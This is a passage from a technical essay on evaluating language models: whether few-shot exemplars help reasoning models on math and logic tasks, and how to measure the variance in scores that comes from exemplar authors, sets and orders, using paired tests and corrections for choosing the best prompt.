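The choices described so far assume that the prompt contains exemplars. That was sensible in 2022, when a few hand-written rationales usually gave the best scores on problems with several steps. Recent models write out their reasoning without examples, and several studies from 2025 and 2026 found that exemplars lower these models' accuracy. Without exemplars, an evaluator would also not have to decide who should write them, which puzzles to use or how to order them. But most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and one study found that exemplars raise accuracy.

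### What training for long reasoning changes

A model trained only to continue text was trained on solutions in many styles, from one-line answers to full proofs, and exemplars make one of those styles more likely. A reasoning model already tends strongly toward its own style. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company DeepSeek trained such a model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded responses more likely.

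Their first version, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, wrote 16 responses to each question. A program rewarded a response for a correct final answer and for keeping to a simple format, but nothing in the reward specified how the reasoning should go. If $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, the training made that response more or less likely according to

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\mathrm{sd}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

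Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. Then $A_i$ is about 1.7 for the correct ones and −0.6 for the rest, so training moves the model towards whatever reasoning produced the correct ones. Over thousands of such steps, the responses became much longer, and the model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

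Guo and colleagues skipped the usual first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate solutions written by people. They suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit what the model could discover, and they point out that human solutions often leave out reflection and checking. They were writing about training data, but exemplars often leave out the same steps. The first cookbook rationale, for example, has eight short sentences and includes no check of the result. A short rationale like this can do harm even if it is entirely correct, because a reasoning model that imitated it would stop at its first answer instead of testing it against the rules and possibly catching a mistake.

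DeepSeek-R1, the version that DeepSeek recommends to users, was also trained on some readable, conversational reasoning. Guo and colleagues report that few-shot prompting "consistently degrades its performance", and they advise users to describe the problem directly and state the output format. They give no figures, so readers can't tell how large the loss is or which tasks it affects.

### Exemplars from crowd workers and from the model itself

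In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the loss for three models from 2024 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. Mistral tuned Mathstral-7B for mathematical reasoning, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are general-purpose models. The researchers call Mathstral, and in places Qwen, "reasoning-specialized", but none of the three is a reasoning model like DeepSeek-R1.

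They drew exemplars at random from the training problems and averaged each score over ten runs. Some prompts used the solutions that come with GSM8K, which crowd workers wrote. Others used solutions that the tested model had written itself, provided that the final answer was right. These are the accuracies in percent, with eight exemplars where the prompt has any:

| Prompt | Mathstral | Qwen2.5 | Llama 3.1 |
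|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 83.8 | 88.6 | 67.3 |
| Question and "Let's think step by step" | 86.1 | 90.9 | 81.4 |
| Crowd workers' exemplars | 73.0 | 86.4 | 79.8 |
| Model's own exemplars | 83.3 | 89.4 | 75.8 |
| Model's own exemplars, written after "Let's think step by step" | 85.5 | 91.5 | 82.0 |

Mathstral scored about 11 points lower with the crowd workers' exemplars than without exemplars. Its best score with 1 to 16 of them was 74.2%. When its own solutions were used as exemplars instead, nearly all of the loss disappeared, but it never beat the corresponding prompt without exemplars. The remaining gaps are well under a point, so these exemplars seem to have neither helped nor harmed Mathstral.

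The loss for Qwen is less certain. Pushkin and colleagues write that it scored no more than 83.4% with the crowd workers' exemplars, but their table includes a score of 87.6% with four of them. That is only 1 point below its score with the question alone, and the difference could be due to chance.

Llama gained more than 12 points from the crowd workers' exemplars and slightly more from the single sentence. Asked in one problem how much water is in a mixture of two fruit drinks, Llama began with "16 liters", reached the correct figure of 15 partway through its explanation, and then went back to 16. Mathstral worked through the same problem in order and got 15. Llama apparently needed a prompt that made it reason before answering, and either the exemplars or the sentence could do that.

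Pushkin and colleagues explain the results as a trade-off between guidance and distraction. An exemplar encourages the model to write out its steps, but it also pulls the model towards an unfamiliar style and format. If the model would have written out its steps anyway, only the distraction remains. Mathstral's results fit this explanation well, since exemplars in its own style barely lower its scores.

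The 10-point gap between Mathstral's scores with crowd workers' exemplars and with exemplars it wrote itself is a large author effect. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, GSM8K scores with the three authors' exemplars differed by at most 3.3 points. Better training evidently doesn't always make the author irrelevant. The two sets of exemplars didn't use exactly the same problems, but both drew on the same pool of 7,500, so the choice of problems is unlikely to explain much of the gap. A careful author might also have done better than the crowd workers. The paper gives only averages over the ten draws, so it isn't clear how close the best draw came to the zero-shot score.

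### When exemplars only fix the format

Pushkin's team also scored the same responses in two ways. In one, a program looked for the marker that precedes the final answer in GSM8K's own solutions. In the other, the researchers asked the model to restate its final answer as a single number. The results for Qwen with the crowd workers' exemplars show how misleading the first method can be:

| Exemplars | Responses with a readable answer (%) | Accuracy by the marker (%) | Accuracy by restated answer (%) |
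|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.0 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 17.6 | 14.7 | 85.8 |
| 4 | 60.1 | 52.8 | 87.6 |
| 8 | 83.9 | 72.9 | 86.4 |
| 16 | 95.4 | 81.1 | 84.5 |

Additional exemplars only helped Qwen put the marker in the right place. The third and fourth columns score the same solutions, and dividing the third column by the second gives an accuracy of 84% to 88% in every row. Qwen's real accuracy was slightly lower with 16 exemplars than with one. An evaluator who saw only the third column would wrongly conclude that Qwen could hardly do arithmetic until it had seen several exemplars.

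An explicit instruction about the answer format worked much faster. With the instruction and one exemplar, Qwen scored 83.3% by the marker, but its accuracy by restated answer fell from 86.9% to 83.4%. The instruction may have led Qwen to imitate the terse style of the crowd workers' solutions as well as the marker. If so, a prompt can make a model's answers easier to read while making its reasoning worse.

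Cheng and colleagues found a related fault in the software that many researchers use to test models on GSM8K. Their prompts asked for the final answer in a box, but the software took the last number in the response. Exemplars appeared to help because the models copied the exemplars' closing sentence, which put the answer last. After they corrected the software to read the box, zero-shot prompting beat every number of exemplars they had tried with the old scoring. They then tested several methods of selecting exemplars with the corrected scoring, and zero-shot prompting was as good or better in most cases.

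They suggest that strong models mostly ignore exemplars, but one of their results complicates this. Llama 3.1 8B made 183 errors on GSM8K without exemplars and 182 with eight, but it got only 91 questions wrong both times. Exemplars therefore changed whether the answer was right on about 14% of the test. The model's outputs contained no deliberate randomness, so the different prompt must have caused most of these changes, though an equally large change in wording might have had the same effect. The exemplars made almost no difference to the average score, but they clearly matter to an evaluator who wants to know which puzzles a model can solve.

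### Longer exemplars for reasoning models

Rationales from 2022 are short and simple compared with a reasoning model's, so better ones might help. Cheng's team tried using solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and by Qwen2.5-Max, a stronger model from the same family as the models they tested, as exemplars. These usually worked better than traditional exemplars, but only occasionally better than no exemplars. The tested models weren't reasoning models, so they may not have been able to use long solutions.

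In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) ran a fairer test on three Qwen3 models and two distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. For each test question, a program found the most similar problems in a collection of 114,000 and added them to the prompt along with DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning. The distilled models therefore saw exemplars in the style they had learned in training.

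All five models did worse with these exemplars than without them. On the 2025 AIME, one exemplar lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16 points, and three lowered it by as much as 35. On GPQA Diamond, the set of difficult science questions, the losses were 1 to 5 points with one exemplar and 4 to 8 with three. The AIME has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points, so the individual figures are rough. Still, every model lost accuracy on both tests, and the losses grew as the researchers added exemplars. The shortness of human rationales can't easily explain these results on its own.

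Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the losses. The first is that a model may treat a similar-looking problem as if it were the same problem. This idea is more convincing than their example, which presents a correct conclusion as a misapplied shortcut. The exemplar divides the digits 1 to 8 into two groups with sums of about 18. The test problem asks for eight-digit numbers that use each of these digits once and are divisible by 22, and the model concludes that the digits in odd and even positions must each add up to 18. This is correct because the digits add up to 36, so the difference between the two sums must be even, and divisibility by 11 requires it to be a multiple of 11. A difference of 22 would require one group to add up to 7, but four different digits add up to at least 10, so the difference must be 0. The model may still have gone wrong elsewhere or reached this step without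 justifying it.

The second reason is that a model may fail to carry over the useful part of a method. In the example, which resembles a logic game, the exemplar lists pairs of neighbors that are not allowed to occur together. In the test problem, people choose from 16 chairs in a row so that nobody has a neighbor on both sides. Listing the forbidden groups of three would have been a good start, but the model applied the exemplar's rule and assumed that no two people could sit next to each other.

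This mistake is easy to make in logic games because similar rules recur with small differences. In the cookbook game, K and N must come out in the same season. Another game might only forbid K and N from both coming out in the fall, so they could come out in different seasons. A model that has just read several hundred words about the first rule could easily apply it in the second game.

Wang's team also tried removing the exemplars after the model had written its reasoning, so that it gave its final answer from the question and that reasoning alone. In the formula for few-shot prompting given earlier, this removes $E$ from the second factor but not the first. Accuracy partly recovered but stayed below the zero-shot level, so the exemplars seem to have affected both the reasoning and the step from reasoning to answer.

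In the basic version of their own method, the model first compares the exemplar with the test question and writes down which ideas carry over. It then solves the question without seeing the exemplar's reasoning. This raised a 7-billion-parameter distilled model's score on the AIME from 42.0% to 48.0%. But the method uses several model calls for each question, and taking the most common of three zero-shot answers gave 46.7%. The remaining difference is less than half a problem, which is too little to show that the exemplar helped. A longer version, in which the model also revises its reasoning, reached 51.3%, but taking the most common of 32 zero-shot answers gave 52.0% with roughly as many calls.

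### A study in which exemplars helped

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, reached the opposite conclusion with similar distilled models. They tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, giving them the question alone, with five short exemplars, or with "Let's think step by step". At least one of the two additions usually raised accuracy, sometimes by a lot. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 10.0% on the 2024 AIME with the question alone, 43.3% with five exemplars, and 56.7% with one exemplar.

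However, the scores without exemplars look far too low. The 7-billion-parameter model got 6.7% on the AIME and 35.7% on GSM8K. Wang and colleagues measured 42% for a model of the same name and size on the following year's AIME, which is about as difficult. A model that can solve that many AIME problems should be able to solve most of the grade-school problems in GSM8K.

The format of the prompt is a likely cause. For most of the distilled models, Ge's team used the labels "Question" and "Answer" instead of the conversational format that such models usually use. The team also always took the most probable next word, which can make a model repeat itself. Without exemplars, some responses contained fewer than 30 tokens of reasoning, while on the AIME the 7-billion-parameter model produced phrases like "Wait" an average of 435 times per problem. The models often seem to have either skipped their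 usual reasoning or got stuck in it.

The 8-billion model provides a useful check, because its prompt used the labels "User" and "Assistant". Accuracies are in percent.

| Test | 7B, question only | 7B, five exemplars | 8B, question only | 8B, five exemplars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 35.7 | 81.1 | 78.2 | 69.1 |
| ASDiv | 60.2 | 88.8 | 84.9 | 81.7 |
| SAT mathematics | 81.2 | 96.9 | 65.6 | 87.5 |
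| MATH | 29.4 | 67.2 | 64.3 | 66.7 |
| AMC 2023 | 17.5 | 57.5 | 62.5 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 23.3 |

The 7-billion-parameter model gained accuracy on all six tests, while the 8-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on four. The two also come from different base models, so the labels may not fully explain the difference. Still, the pattern suggests that the exemplars mainly compensated for a prompt that had kept the 7-billion model from working normally. If so, exemplars would help less with a prompt that lets a model reason as it was trained to.

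The study also gives some of the clearest evidence that reasoning models imitate the length of exemplars. With five exemplars, correct responses to MATH problems clustered around only 100 tokens of reasoning. Shorter reasoning helps a model that would otherwise repeat "Wait" hundreds of times, but probably not one that was using the extra length to check its work.

Manik and Wang (2026), in *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models*, found that whether few-shot prompting raises or lowers scores can depend on the model. The larger of two Gemma 4 models scored 79.4% on GSM8K with zero-shot prompting and 68.1% with few-shot, and its score on the easier MATH problems fell from 69.3% to 57.1%. The smaller model's score fell from 79.0% to 75.2% on GSM8K but rose from 63.0% to 69.3% on MATH. Each score is based on 238 questions, so chance could explain the smaller model's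 changes, but probably not the larger model's losses.

This study capped each response at 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MATH, which a reasoning model can easily use up before it reaches an answer. Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning gave no readable answer in at least 95% of its GSM8K responses. Under a tight cap, an exemplar may raise the score just by making the model finish sooner. Manik and Wang's comparison is therefore relevant to someone who has to save computing time, but it doesn't show what the models could do with enough tokens.

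### Eight reasoning models on the LSAT

Ku's study of the current LSAT is the recent work closest to logic games, although it covers only Logical Reasoning and Reading Comprehension. The eight models included OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and two small distilled models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Ku gave each model three prompts. One simply asked for the answer, another described an LSAT instructor with a perfect score and prescribed a method for eliminating options, and the last told the model to reply with only a letter.

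No model did consistently better with any of these prompts. For an older model, the letter-only prompt would amount to standard prompting and prevent any written reasoning, but a reasoning model still reasons before it gives the letter. Asking such a model to think step by step therefore adds little, and the distinction between standard and zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting largely no longer applies.

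Reasoning itself did improve accuracy. Ku could switch it off in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, and without it their accuracy on the 1,037 older questions fell by 3.4 and 2.5 points, respectively. Both lost nearly 4 points on Logical Reasoning questions.

Shuffling the answer options changed the six strongest models' total scores by at most 0.3 points. The two small models' totals also hardly changed, but shuffling changed whether they were right on 25% and 30% of the questions. Much of this was probably random variation, because when the small models answered each question five times, all five answers agreed on only 35% and 45% of the questions. Taking the most common of the five answers raised the small models' accuracy by about 4 and 5 points, and the stronger models' by less than 2.

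A small test can exaggerate the differences between prompts. On the 77 questions of the April 2025 exam, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.2%, 59.7% and 70.1% with the three prompts, and a standard statistical test gave a 1% probability of such differences arising by chance. On the 1,037 older questions, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 1.5 points, compared with 17 on the exam.

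Ku's study doesn't show whether to use exemplars on logic games, because it tested neither exemplars nor logic games. The strongest models also had little room to improve. GPT-5, for example, missed only about 12 of the 1,037 questions.

But a score near the ceiling can still fall, as it did when Ku switched off the reasoning. If short rationales make a strong model stop reasoning early, a test on the same 1,037 questions could probably detect it. Adding a fourth prompt with a few hand-written exemplars to the study would be useful and would take little work.

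### Logic games and grid puzzles

The few-shot comparisons above used mathematics, science and other question sets, but no logic games or grid puzzles. The most direct evidence on logic games is still from Malik's thesis, in which GPT-4 lost nine points with the best of four exemplar prompts. That agrees with the newer results, but GPT-4 is an old model and the test was small.

The recent AR-LSAT scores mentioned earlier come from Ni and colleagues' method, which uses three exemplars, so they don't show what the models would score with the question alone. Testing DeepSeek-R1, which scored 83%, with and without exemplars would be more informative than doing the same with Kimi-K2.5, which is already near the ceiling.

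No one has yet run this test on logic puzzles, but there are three reasons to expect the results on mathematics to carry over. DeepSeek's training rewarded correct answers to logic, mathematics and programming problems, so its models have probably learned ways of working through puzzles too. A game also states all its rules, so an exemplar can't supply a missing fact. And short rationales tend to leave out the work of checking an arrangement against the rules.

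The main reason for doubt is that planning is often the hard part of a logic game, and a good exemplar might show a plan that the model wouldn't think of. This benefit is probably small for a model that can write thousands of words and try several approaches, but it could be larger for one that commits to its first approach. Any guess is worth little without a test, because the sizes of the benefit and the distraction are both unknown for these puzzles.

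### Where exemplars still help

Exemplars still help weak and old models. After correcting for answer format, Cheng and colleagues found that exemplars clearly raised the accuracy of Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and the original Qwen-7B. Qwen2.5-1.5B did best without exemplars, although it is much smaller than Llama 2 7B and Qwen-7B. A model's training is therefore a better guide than its size to whether exemplars will help. On logic games, such weak models may score near 20% with any prompt, a floor effect that would hide the benefit.

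Exemplars probably also help base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions. Cheng's team left these models out because they often repeated themselves or ignored the instructions. If a base model ignores a request to end its answer with a letter, the obvious alternative is to show it a few exemplars that end that way.

Exemplars can also supply information that the question lacks. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), 30 exemplars raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 76.8% to 91.3% at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels of sentiment. The labeled reviews give the model a fair idea of where one level ends and the next begins, which a review alone doesn't state. The result is a clear exception to DeepSeek's claim that few-shot prompting consistently harms the model, but it has little bearing on logic games, which have no such unstated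 conventions.

An unusual output format is the most relevant exception for puzzles. An LSAT question needs only a letter, which a one-sentence instruction can request. A zebra puzzle may require a complete grid, and a program may reject a correct solution because a column is missing. In *Focused Chain-of-Thought*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2025) used two exemplars to get the format right when they asked GPT-5 mini to rewrite word problems as labeled lists of facts. They didn't report whether an instruction alone would have been enough.

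An exemplar meant to demonstrate the answer format doesn't need a rationale. Cheng's team replaced the questions and reasoning in their exemplars with meaningless letters, keeping only the closing phrase, and the exemplars still made the answers easier for the uncorrected software to read. For a grid puzzle, an evaluator could show one completed grid with invented names and no reasoning, which would demonstrate the format with less risk of steering how the model solves the puzzle.

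Struppek and colleagues also suggest helping a model by reorganizing the question, without demonstrating any reasoning. When Qwen3 32B received each MATH problem rewritten as a list of facts, it used about 2,300 tokens per problem instead of 4,400. It solved the same share of problems in at least one of five attempts, though this measure could hide a drop in accuracy on a single attempt. Logic games would suit the same treatment, with one numbered line per rule. However, the person or model rewriting the game might misstate a rule, and the solving model could not check it against the original.

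For a current reasoning model on LSAT games, it is sensible to start with the question, an instruction about the answer format, the model's own conversational format and a generous length limit. Exemplars should be added only if they raise accuracy on development questions. An evaluator who needs them to reproduce an older score can also run the zero-shot prompt to check whether a low score is due to the exemplars rather than the model.

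## Measuring how much a score depends on the exemplars

An evaluator who uses exemplars can measure how much they affect the score. This takes more work than an ordinary evaluation because several people have to write rationales, but a modest version needs only about 30 rationales and 4,600 model responses.

### Designing the experiment

The evaluator first runs a pilot with one prompt to check that the score is well above chance and well below the maximum. As a rule of thumb, a score between 35% and 85% on five-option questions leaves room for another author's prompt to do better or worse. If the score falls outside that range, the evaluator needs different questions or a different model.

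Next, several authors, preferably at least five, write rationales for the same exemplars. They should work independently and without seeing any scores, because if an author revises a prompt after each test, its score partly reflects how long they kept revising. Someone other than the author should then check each rationale for logical errors.

All authors should use the same closing sentence. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, shows what can happen otherwise. Messing tested models on questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, with five differently worded prompts. With four of them, accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3%, and prompts accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the average score. The fifth prompt didn't ask for a letter, and many responses broke off before they reached an answer.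 Messing excluded it, but counting those responses as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%.

The evaluator then tests every combination of the choices. Each author writes rationales for every exemplar set, and each set appears in the same few orders regardless of who wrote its rationales. Five authors, two sets of three exemplars and two orders per set make 20 prompts. If one author wrote only for the first set and another only for the second, the evaluator couldn't tell whether a difference in scores came from the author or the puzzles.

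Finally, researchers have to test every prompt on the same questions. Manik and Wang did this when they compared seven models and three ways of prompting, and they saved the question identifiers so that others could repeat the comparison. The prompts changed the ranking of the models, which a study with one prompt could not have detected. The answer key is also worth checking first. In Manik and Wang's original version of TruthfulQA, a test about common misconceptions, option A was correct for all 500 questions, so they had to shuffle the options and run the test again.

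### The sources of variation

A simple model splits each result into parts. Let $y$ be 1 if the model answers question $q$ correctly on run $r$, using author $a$'s rationales for exemplar set $s$ in order $o$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$y_{asoqr} = \mu + A_a + S_s + O_{so} + Q_q + I_{asoq} + D_{asoqr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall accuracy, and $A$, $S$ and $O$ are the effects of the author, the set and the order. $Q$ reflects how easy the question is. The interaction $I$ is positive when a particular prompt suits a particular question unusually well. $D$ is decoding noise, the variation between runs of the same prompt on the same question. A fuller model would also have terms for combinations of author, set and order, because an author may write well about one set and badly about another.

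If each part varies independently with variance $\sigma^2$, the average score has the variance

$$\frac{\sigma_A^2}{n_a}+\frac{\sigma_S^2}{n_s}+\frac{\sigma_O^2}{n_s n_o}+\frac{\sigma_Q^2}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma_I^2}{n_a n_s n_o n_q}+\frac{\sigma_D^2}{n_a n_s n_o n_q n_r}$$

for $n_a$ authors, $n_s$ sets, $n_o$ orders per set, $n_q$ questions and $n_r$ runs. This adapts a formula that Messing uses to plan evaluations. The number of questions appears only in the last three terms, so adding questions does nothing about the luck of having picked a good or bad author. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about language models that act as judges: more questions cannot compensate for using too few judges.

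An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how much the design matters. Suppose that a model gets about half of the questions right, and that the standard deviation of its score is 4 points between authors, 2 between sets and 2 between orders. Suppose also that half of the variance of a single answer comes from lasting differences in question difficulty, and the rest from interaction and decoding.

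| Design | Responses | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, 230 questions | 230 | 5.9 |
| One prompt, 230 questions, 20 runs | 4,600 | at least 5.4 |
| One prompt, 4,600 questions | 4,600 | 5.0 |
| 20 prompts (5 authors, 2 sets, 2 orders), 230 questions | 4,600 | 3.5 |

The usual standard-error formula gives only 3.3 points for the first design instead of 5.9. Most of the difference is due to the author. If prompts hardly mattered, with standard deviations of only 1 point each for author, set and order, the third design would have a smaller standard error than the fourth (1.9 points against 2.6). A small pilot can show which situation applies.

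On MMLU, Messing found that questions accounted for about 80% of the variance. Messing's planning method therefore added questions first, and added new prompts only when the questions ran out. With larger budgets, its error was about half that of a method that used only one prompt. Questions run out quickly for logic games because the supply is small and fixed.

Standard statistical software can estimate all of these variances at once with a mixed-effects model. The model must account for the crossed design, because the 20 prompts in the example come from only five people and so are not 20 independent samples. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026), which studies measurements inside a model rather than accuracy, crossed six options with six others to make 36 prompts. Treating those prompts as independent gave a reliability of 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the correct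 analysis gave 0.26.

A single run per prompt and question can't separate the interaction between prompt and question from decoding noise, so *Ask Which, Not How Good* uses three runs. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures models' sensitivity to rewording, assumes that repeated runs hardly differ, so it treats its estimate of the prompt's influence as an upper limit. Setting a model to always choose the most probable word doesn't solve this problem, because it hides most of the variation without making the model's answer any more certain.

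Comparing two exemplar sets can reveal a large difference in scores, but two sets are too few to measure how much scores vary across sets in general. With two, the 95% interval for the standard deviation runs from 0.4 to 32 times the estimate. Reporting the two sets' scores separately is more honest than presenting a variance.

### The coin-flip scores as an example

Wei and colleagues published enough information about their coin-flip experiment to work through part of this calculation. Their three authors' average scores, 99.6%, 77.5% and 71.4%, have a mean of 82.8% and a variance of

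$$\frac{16.8^2 + 5.3^2 + 11.4^2}{3-1} \approx 220$$

The standard deviation is the square root, 14.8 points. Some of this is order noise, because each author's score is an average over only five random orders. The standard deviations between orders were 0.3, 7.9 and 11.1 points, so the average variance between orders was

$$\frac{0.3^2 + 7.9^2 + 11.1^2}{3} \approx 62$$

Averaging over five orders reduces this to about 12. Subtracting it leaves $220 - 12 = 208$, or a standard deviation of 14.4 points, so order noise explains very little of the difference between the averages. It would matter more in a study that used one random order per author. The total variance would then be about $208 + 62 = 270$, and the author would account for roughly three quarters of it.

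The 14.4 points still include variation between one author's drafts and chance variation from using a single sample of questions. The three order figures also differ too much for a single order variance to describe them well. A fuller model would include an interaction between author and order.

A bigger problem is that there were only three authors. If $s$ is the standard deviation of $n$ authors' scores, and authors in general have normally distributed scores, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is

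$$s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.975}}} \quad\text{to}\quad s\sqrt{\frac{n-1}{\chi^2_{0.025}}}$$

where the two $\chi^2$ values are percentiles of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom. For three authors they are 7.38 and 0.051. With $s = 14.8$, the interval runs from about 8 to over 90 points.

The upper limit is impossible, since scores between 0% and 100% can't have a standard deviation above 50. The calculation assumes a normal distribution, which has no ceiling, and a score of 99.6% fits that assumption poorly. Converting the scores to log-odds removes the ceiling but makes the first author stand out even more, at 5.5 against 1.2 and 0.9. The lower limit relies on the same assumption but is more useful, and it suggests that the author effect on this task was at least moderately large.

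Adding authors narrows the interval quickly at first. It runs from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate with five authors, from 0.7 to 1.8 times with ten, and from 0.8 to 1.5 times with twenty. Scores from five authors are enough to distinguish a standard deviation of 2 points from one of 15, but not from one of 4.

Reports should also give an interval for the average score that allows for the choice of authors. For the coin flips, this interval is 82.8% plus or minus 37 points, which again extends above 100%. The half-width of such an interval is 2.5 standard deviations of the scores across authors when there are three authors, 1.2 with five and 0.7 with ten.

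### Comparing two prompts on the same questions

Often the evaluator wants to know whether one author's prompt really beats another's. The least efficient way to find out is to give each prompt its own questions. To detect a true difference $\delta$ with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result at the usual 5% level, each prompt then needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

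questions. For a 5-point difference near 50% accuracy, this is about 1,570 questions per prompt, or 3,140 altogether, which is more than the whole of AR-LSAT contains.

When both prompts face the same questions, a paired test can ignore the questions that both got right or both got wrong. McNemar's test does this. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the first prompt got right and $c$ the number that only the second got right. If the prompts are equally good, each of these $b+c$ questions is like a fair coin toss, and

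$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. With fewer than about 25 such questions, it is safer to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly.

In the earlier comparison of valid and invalid arithmetic rationales, the model answered 134 questions correctly only with the valid prompt and 62 only with the invalid one, so the statistic is $72^2/196 = 26$, far above 3.84. The 9-point difference is 5.2 standard errors with the paired method, but would be 3.6 if the two scores had come from separate samples of 800 questions each.

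The number of questions needed for a paired test depends on $d$, the share on which exactly one prompt is right:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times d}{\delta^2}$$

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) offers a way to estimate $d$, the share of questions on which two prompts disagree, in advance. Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests and found that when two models have similar accuracy $p$, the variance of the difference between their scores on a question is usually close to $p(1-p)$. At 50% accuracy, $d$ would then be about 0.25, and detecting a 5-point difference would take about 785 questions, half as many as each prompt needs in an unpaired test. The rule comes from pairs of models, but it fits the two arithmetic prompts well, since they disagreed on 24.5% of the questions.

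With the 230 questions of AR-LSAT, the smallest difference a paired test would detect with 80% power is about 9 points, compared with 13 for two unpaired samples of that size. So even the paired test will miss many author effects that matter in practice.

Averaging several runs of each question can make even smaller differences detectable. In Wang's example, two models score about 50% on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The difference between them has to be about 11 points to be significant in an unpaired test, 8 in a paired test, and 2 to 4 in a paired test with averaging.

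This is compatible with Messing's result that repeating each MMLU question three times wasted money, giving errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those of the planned design. Messing was estimating one model's accuracy, where the choice of questions is the main source of error. A paired comparison cancels out much of the difference in difficulty between questions, so decoding noise makes up a larger share of the remaining error. Repeated runs are therefore more useful for comparing two authors than for measuring an average.

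Questions about the same logic game are not independent, so a simple solution is to calculate the difference in score between the two prompts for each game and treat the roughly 40 games as the sample. Five authors' prompts also form ten possible pairs, so one "significant" difference at the 5% level would not be surprising even if all five prompts were equally good.

McNemar's test can show that one model beats another with a particular prompt, but the result may not hold for other prompts. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) compared the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 with different prompt formats. When one version led by at least 2 points with one format, the other had a 14% chance of leading by at least 2 points with another format. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were significant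 by McNemar's test on 1,000 questions.

To compare models across authors, an evaluator can therefore calculate the difference between the models' scores for each author and use those differences as the data. Suppose one model leads by 6, 2, 7 and 5 points with four authors' prompts and trails by 1 point with the fifth. The average lead is 3.8 points with a standard error of 1.5, which is just short of statistical significance with only five authors.

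### Why the best prompt flatters a model

Researchers often try several prompts and report the highest score. Even if all the prompts are equally good, one of them will be the luckiest. If their scores are independent and normally distributed, the expected value of the highest is

$$\mu + e_K\,\sigma$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $e_K$ depends on the number of prompts $K$. It is about 1.2 for five prompts, 1.5 for ten and 1.9 for twenty. Messing uses the same formula to estimate how much a developer can gain by testing many versions and publishing one.

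In Malik's search on in-and-out games, the best of the 32 runs scored 5.4 points above the average. With a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2 points, the highest-scoring of 32 equally good prompts would be expected to score about 4 points above the mean, so decoding noise alone could explain most of that gap.

Prompts usually differ in quality, so only part of the best prompt's lead is luck. Suppose that the true accuracies of five prompts have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, and that luck on a 230-question test adds error with the same standard deviation. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 3.3 points. On average, the best of the five will score 3.8 points above the mean on this test, but only half that far above it on new questions.

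The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another. AR-LSAT's development questions are suitable for choosing the prompt. All the questions about one game must be in the same set. The evaluator should then run only the chosen prompt on the test questions, since running several and switching to a better one would bring the problem back.

This makes the reported score fair, but it doesn't guarantee that the chosen prompt is the best. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, tested 20 zero-shot prompts on GSM8K and MMLU with three small models, using five random samples of questions for each. With 200 questions, the full rankings from different samples agreed fairly well, with average correlations between 0.60 and 0.91. But the same prompt ranked first in two samples only 0% to 30% of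 the time, depending on the model and task, compared with 5% expected by chance. Bad prompts reliably ranked low, while the order of the good ones was mostly luck.

Du and colleagues suggest choosing the prompt with the highest lower confidence bound,

$$\bar{s}_i - z\,\frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{K}}$$

where $\bar{s}_i$ is prompt $i$'s average score over $K$ samples, $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of those scores, and $z$, which they set to 1, determines the size of the penalty. They chose a prompt on four of the samples and tested it on the fifth. Compared with simply taking the highest average, the bound did better in 6 of 18 comparisons, worse in 4 and exactly the same in 8. Its largest gain was from 22.8% to 31.2%, but with standard deviations of about 13 points. They conclude that the method consistently matches or improves on the average for GSM8K, though it did worse there in two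 of nine cases. The evidence for it is weak, and an evaluator loses little by using the plain average.

Luck widens the range between the lowest and highest scores, because both are extremes. If luck gives each score a standard deviation of 2.3 points, ten equally good prompts tested on 230 questions would typically show a range of about 7 points. The range also grows with the number of prompts. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen it by at least 5 points on about 17% of their tasks. A published range is therefore hard to interpret without the number of prompts and questions.

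### Evaluating over hundreds of prompts

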